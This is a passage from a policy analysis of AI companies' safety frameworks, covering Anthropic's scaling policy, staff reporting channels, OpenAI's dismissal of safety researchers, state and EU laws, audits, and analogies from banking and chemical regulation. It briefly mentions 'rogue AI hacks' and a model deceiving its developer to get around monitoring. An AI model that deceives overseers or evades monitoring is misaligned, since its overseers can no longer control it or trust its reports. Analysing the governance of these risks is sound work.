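Anthropic's evidence standard may also be too strict. It promises to match its rivals only if it has "strong evidence" that all those at the top level can argue convincingly that they are safe, whereas in the two-company example a 30% chance was enough to justify going first. The policy still leaves Anthropic free to go first, as it did in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models. The exception in version 2.0 included a promise worth restoring, that if Anthropic lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Williams and Freund think the company should now press harder for regulation, since it blames the lack of collective action for its own weaker promises.

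### Staff who report a breach

Employees often learn before the board does that leaders are ignoring a safety plan. Anthropic's policy gives them some protection:

- They can report possible breaches anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer.
- The company must investigate promptly, and it updates the board on reports every quarter. If it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public.
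- It promises to protect people who report from retaliation.
- It won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy, which added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might breach the RSP. The informal option could be useful because an engineer who isn't sure that an unfiltered contractor account breaks a rule may be willing to ask about it but not to file an accusation.

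Anthropic's checks on its leadership have gaps. The RSP guarantees that a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer will reach a board member directly, but it doesn't guarantee this for complaints about the chief executive. Fewer employees may also see the complete evidence. All staff with regular clearance used to receive the fully unredacted Risk Report. Since July, Anthropic has had to share it with at least 200 employees, though everyone with regular clearance still gets a version with minimal redactions. The company reasonably explained that some of the information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing organisation.

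A more basic limit is that staff can report only breaches of the current policy, and it is not a breach for leaders to change the policy if they follow the procedure for doing so. An employee who thought in February that dropping the commitment to pause was dangerous could object, resign or speak publicly, but had nothing to report as noncompliance.

OpenAI's staff can report possible breaches under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. They can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. An employee could then notice when leaders had overruled the group.

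### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. All three disputed the company's account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). The table combines the letter with their public statements.

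| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, technical contact for METR in the investigation | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang, who co-led work on safety cases | She had accessed an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
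| Balesni, who worked on keeping models easy to monitor | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he kept his managers informed |

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that, according to the company, each had broken the rules more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed "strongly" with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators inside the company. METR declined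 to comment.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published specific allegations, either because it is protecting confidential material or because it has none to make. The researchers have an obvious interest in their own version, but it is detailed enough to check. Wang's requests to the IT department, for example, should be on record. Both sides could also be partly right. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, so someone may have broken a rule in good faith.

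The dismissals may discourage other staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. According to Wang, the message to colleagues was that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR published a detailed report on the break-in but relied on records and contacts that OpenAI provided, and one of those contacts has since lost his job.

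Dismissing staff is also one way a company can enforce its plan on its teams. Leaders can dismiss a manager who hides a failed safeguard, or a researcher who tells an evaluator that the leaders are hiding one. A company could reduce the danger by having an independent director review the evidence before it dismisses anyone who works on safety or with outside evaluators, and by giving its reasons in writing. This might take a week, during which the company could suspend the person's access to stop any real leak immediately. The company should also publish rules on what staff may tell evaluators, as the three researchers asked OpenAI to do.

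Employees have much more power together than through any reporting channel. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for slower development so that safety could catch up. In September Altman promised outside evaluators wider access to the company, though he was also following Anthropic's example. But in 2023 OpenAI's staff had used the same power to bring Altman back as chief executive after the board removed him. Many employees own shares in their company, so if a board tried to hold its leaders to a costly safety commitment, the staff could support either side.

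## Regulators and laws behind a company's plan

A government doesn't need the agreement of a company's staff or shareholders. It can fine the company, and in some cases order it to take a product off the market. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now all have rules about safety frameworks. How much such rules help depends on which duty they create:

- A duty to have a plan means that the company must write a safety framework and publish it.
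- A duty to follow the plan means that the company breaks the law if it doesn't do what its framework promises.
- A duty to have a good plan means that somebody outside the company can find the framework too weak and make the company improve it.

Suppose a company's whole framework is a promise to test each new model for one day. The company could satisfy a law that requires it to have a plan and follow it by publishing this promise and testing each model for a day. A regulator could object that one day is too short only if the law also required the plan to be good.

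### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The table compares California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the amended New York text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The EU penalties in the table come from the AI Act itself.

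| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often must the company review its framework? | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework or the company's adherence to it |
| How must it disclose changes? | It publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | The same | It keeps a log of changes with reasons, and sends the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
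| Who can reject a weak framework? | Nobody | Nobody, but a state office can add reporting rules | The European Commission can demand stronger safeguards, though it doesn't approve frameworks in advance |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

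The main duties in both state laws apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies' frameworks must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and what would cause the company to update the framework. New York's law requires companies to cover these topics "in detail", which California's doesn't specify. Neither law sets a minimum standard for any of the ten, so a company could set a threshold that no model is likely to cross this decade.

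The yearly review will make little difference to a company like Anthropic, which published five versions of its policy in five months. California's 30-day rule matters more, but the 30 days begin when the company makes the change. Anthropic published version 3.0 and its reasons on the day the new policy took effect, which is faster than the law requires, and it could still drop its commitment to pause. If the law required companies to publish 30 days before a change, outsiders could at least object before it took effect.

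New York came closer to requiring a good plan. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated an amendment that removed this ban. She signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the maximum fines also fell, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators, like a company's leaders, can weaken a safety rule before it has applied to anyone.

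The amendment also created a state office, funded by the companies, that can write further rules on reporting and publication. Developers in both states must submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. In California a company can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, while in New York the office has to agree to it.

The office got its first full-time employee only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). It began registering developers on 10 November, and a separate enforcement unit was still hiring a week later, EconoTimes reports in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The NDRC's four reviewers showed that a small staff can work, but they had a national target to check local plans against, and New York's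 staff will have nothing similar.

No large developer may operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. This registration is less like a licence than it looks, because the statement need only give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and doesn't have to cover the safety of its models.

The EU comes closest to requiring companies to have a good plan, because the AI Act makes them reduce risks as well as describe them. Under the Code of Practice, a company must check whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework, then report the results to the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It doesn't seem to have rejected a framework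 yet. The code also lets each company propose its own criteria for acceptable risk, so to reject a framework the Commission would first have to argue that those criteria were wrong.

The public learns less from the EU code than from the state laws. The AI Office receives the full framework, but companies must publish only a summary, and only if that helps assess or reduce the risks. Californians can read the whole framework except for redactions, which the company must explain as far as it safely can.

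The rules will also need revising. Policy analysts at artificialintelligenceact.eu want the Commission to review the code regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's main definitions. Yearly review is sensible because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations may soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones that need less computing.

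### Making a company keep its word

Both state laws require a company to comply with its own framework, and this may be their most important provision. An attorney general can now sue a company for breaking its safety policy, whereas before these laws the company risked little more than embarrassment.

California's maximum fine for one violation is small for a large AI developer. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $20 billion can earn an extra $30 million by skipping a promised test and launching early. Even if California is certain to catch it and fines it the maximum of $1 million, the company still gains $29 million. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so a 5% chance of paying it would cancel the gain. SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, so California might count several, and a lawsuit would also damage the company's reputation.

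A company can also avoid a breach by loosening its framework beforehand, writing it vaguely, or keeping its more ambitious promises in a different document. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. It is unclear whether California could fine Anthropic for breaking the RSP. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a prosecutor could argue that the RSP counts as one, whatever Anthropic calls it.

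SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban should also cover the voluntary documents. A company might therefore be easier to sue for falsely claiming that its filters were on than for switching them off.

The attorney general first has to learn of the breach, often from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This protection is strong, but it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so it probably wouldn't apply to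 Korbak's conversations with METR. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

Incident reports are another source of information, but California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, which for property means more than $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but not every break-in involves such deception. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI break-in, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers the narrower approach a mistake.

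California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records, which METR cannot do. In December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill for stronger rules and "speed limits" on AI (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

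The case for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows what a good safety framework contains. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, warns that regulating early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with mandatory transparency, since the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing a list of required tests into law, but a weaker one against letting a regulator reject a plan, because the regulator could change its expectations each year without new legislation.

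### Auditors, required and promised

Illinois has gone further than California and New York on checking whether companies follow their plans. Its law, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must have experience of frontier-model safety and no financial conflict. They assess the company's internal controls and whether the company substantially complies with the law. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted report.

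Such an audit could reveal that a filter had been off for eleven months, but the auditor would also have to judge the plan itself to find that the company had promised too little.

The federal government has obtained promises of audits much sooner. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note, "super intelligence" simply means AI. The Accord set no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed in December:

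- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor. But there is no date by which the auditor must finish, no fine for missing a deadline, and only a month between announcing the controls and having standards for them. Basu (2026) describes the terms partly as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. That seems fair, although a company that publicly promised the president an audit may find it awkward to cancel.

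The Accord would be more useful if each company published what its auditor may inspect and which commitments the auditor will check. Otherwise one company might give its auditor internal records while another gives only its published reports, and both would meet the deadline.

The government could also control who audits developers. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Under the Accord, the company hires the auditor and can presumably replace it. An auditor that needs a federal licence would have more to lose by being lenient.

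### Did mandatory planning reduce pollution?

Requiring companies to have a plan can change their behaviour even if they don't have to follow it. The best evidence comes from American factories. By the 1990s, 14 states required factories to review their use or release of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. The states generally let the factories choose their own goals and methods, and several did not require them to carry out their plans.

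Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, tested the effect of state planning requirements in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). She used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants report their own releases. States adopted the requirements at different times, and some never did, so she could compare how releases changed at plants with and without a requirement.

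Plants that had to plan cut their releases by about 30% more than the others. They were also more likely to prevent pollution at the source, for instance by switching to a less toxic chemical. After about six years, Bennear could no longer detect a difference.

The planning requirement achieved an impressive amount, given that a plant could have written a plan and ignored it. Managers probably found savings they had overlooked, since the company had paid for the chemicals that left through its chimneys. The fading also fits this explanation, because a plant can find its low-cost savings only once. Later plans may have been written only to meet the requirement.

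The result depends partly on self-reported figures, and plants below a certain level of chemical use don't have to report. In a later study, Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts could have come from plants dropping below that level. States that passed planning laws may also have differed from the rest in ways she didn't account for.

AI developers might gain less from compulsory planning than these factories did, because the largest developers had safety frameworks before SB 53. The law should make more difference to a company that had never thought systematically about its risks. Managers at AI companies also have less reason to carry out a plan that nobody enforces, because stronger security and slower releases usually cost money, while making a factory cleaner often saves it.

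### Five years, or before the next change

Chemical plants have a closer equivalent to a safety framework. Since 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has required plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to carry out a process hazard analysis, in which a team works out what could go wrong in each process and how to prevent it. The Environmental Protection Agency has a similar rule to protect people nearby.

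At least every five years, the company must revalidate the analysis, which means updating it and confirming that it still matches the process. The team must include someone with experience of that process and someone who knows the method of analysis. The company must promptly resolve the team's recommendations, record what it did and set a written schedule for the work. It must also audit its own compliance at least every three years.

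Five years would be far too long for an AI developer, but the chemical rules also require safety reviews when a plant changes. Before changing its chemicals, equipment or procedures, a plant must examine how the change affects safety, unless it is only replacing a part with an equivalent one. It must also train the affected workers before starting up again. An AI developer could apply the same rule to a new model, a new tool for its agents or a new group of users. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to check whether the filters covered its contractors before giving them access.

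The weakness is that regulators don't normally approve these analyses. In August 2012 a corroded pipe failed at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Nineteen workers escaped a cloud of flammable vapour, and about 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment after the fire. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, found that the refinery's hazard analysis had not identified this kind of corrosion. Chevron's own specialists had recommended inspecting pipes of this type, but the company hadn't inspected the section that failed.

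The Board also criticised the rules because they required Chevron to analyse hazards but not to reduce the risk to any particular level. California changed its refinery rules in 2017. Refineries must now study how their equipment can deteriorate and consider removing a hazard before they settle for controlling it. The new rules go some way towards requiring a refinery's plan to be good, but California adopted them only after an accident had exposed the gap in the old ones.

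### When regulators can reject the plan

Large American banks have worked under a duty to have a good plan for more than a decade. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required them to write resolution plans, or "living wills", which explain how the bank could go bankrupt without wrecking the rest of the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, review the plans together:

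1. The bank submits its plan.
2. If both agencies find that the plan is not credible, or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, they send the bank a list of deficiencies.
3. The bank must submit a corrected plan by a deadline.
4. If it doesn't fix the deficiencies, the agencies may jointly require more capital or restrict the bank's growth and activities.
5. If it still hasn't fixed them two years later, they may order it to sell parts of its business.

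The largest banks filed their first plans in 2012. In August 2014 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC criticised the plans of eleven banks, but only the FDIC formally found them not credible. Penalties required that finding from both agencies, so none could be imposed. The agencies first rejected plans jointly in April 2016.

| Bank | Decision in April 2016 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street | Both agencies rejected the plan | Both accepted the corrections in December 2016 |
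| Wells Fargo | Both agencies rejected the plan | They rejected its corrections in December 2016 and restricted its business |
| Goldman Sachs | Only the FDIC found it not credible | No joint rejection, so no compulsory resubmission by October |
| Morgan Stanley | Only the Federal Reserve found it not credible | The same |
| Citigroup | Neither agency rejected it, but they noted shortcomings | It had to address these in its next plan |

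Wells Fargo had not corrected two of its three deficiencies, so the agencies barred it from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They also threatened to cap the size of some of its existing businesses if it missed another deadline in March 2017. That April, they accepted its new corrections and lifted the restrictions.

The rejections worked because the agencies told each bank what was wrong, set a deadline for fixing it and could credibly escalate if the bank missed it. The penalty was also proportionate, since it stopped Wells Fargo from expanding but let customers keep using their accounts. An AI regulator could similarly let a company keep running its existing models but forbid it to train or release a more capable one until it had corrected its plan. This would give the company a much stronger incentive to fix the plan than a $1 million fine.

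Requiring two agencies to agree made it harder to reject a plan. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each had a plan that one regulator considered not credible, but neither bank faced the formal consequences because the other regulator did not agree. An AI law would do better to let one competent regulator reject a plan and give the company a quick appeal to a court.

The bank model is also slow. The agencies first jointly rejected plans 45 months after banks filed the first ones. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 2,400-fold in that time. The agencies spent part of that time working out what a credible plan looked like, which an AI regulator would also have to do. They later found that full yearly plans left too little time for review, and a 2019 rule let the biggest banks file every two years, alternating between a full plan and a shorter one on selected topics.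 An AI regulator could alternate in the same way on a faster schedule, perhaps with a full review each year and a narrower one every four months.

Even an approved plan may not work in a crisis. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding up Credit Suisse but arranged for UBS to buy it instead, partly because they feared the effect on markets. None of the eight American banks has failed since 2016, so nobody knows how well their plans would work. AI safeguards are easier to test, because a regulator can attack a company's filters or try to steal a dummy set of model weights without waiting for a disaster.

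### Developers under the fifteenth plan

China is the obvious place to check whether the five-year planning cycle already governs AI companies' safety plans. The country's fifteenth plan covers AI safety in more detail than the fourteenth. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) examines all 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The planners want to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, improve laws and ethical guidelines, and manage risk throughout an AI system's life through monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

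The only specific risks they name are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. They also call for "exploring pathways" towards artificial general intelligence, which suggests an interest in much more capable systems but is too vague to be a target. The NDRC's minister cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, while the safety passages appear to contain no comparable number. Local officials could easily conclude that their superiors will check economic output rather than safety.

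The plan does not appear to require AI companies to write safety frameworks, and there seems to be no public evidence that it has changed one. The timing also counts against such an effect, because Chinese organisations had made safety commitments and published a risk framework before the legislature approved the plan in March 2026. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, joined an international set of safety commitments in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organised by an industry alliance. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk framework with thresholds for severe dangers.

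Xi's remarks to the Party's top leaders in April 2025 may have influenced both the plan and the companies' commitments. Much of the plan's language on risk closely follows those remarks, and companies pay attention to such remarks without waiting for a five-year plan.

Registration has a more direct effect on Chinese developers. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the public. The accompanying standard has included a test in which the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. The regulator can keep a product off the market, a power that California and New York lack. But it uses this power mostly to control content, including political content, so a model could pass with weak protection against theft of the model or loss of control over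 it.

The plan might still matter later, because ministries often take a year or two to turn an Outline into detailed instructions. The NDRC has promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. If that work leads to a sub-plan requiring registered developers to publish capability thresholds, and their thresholds then change, that would be a case of the planning cycle shaping a company's safety plan.
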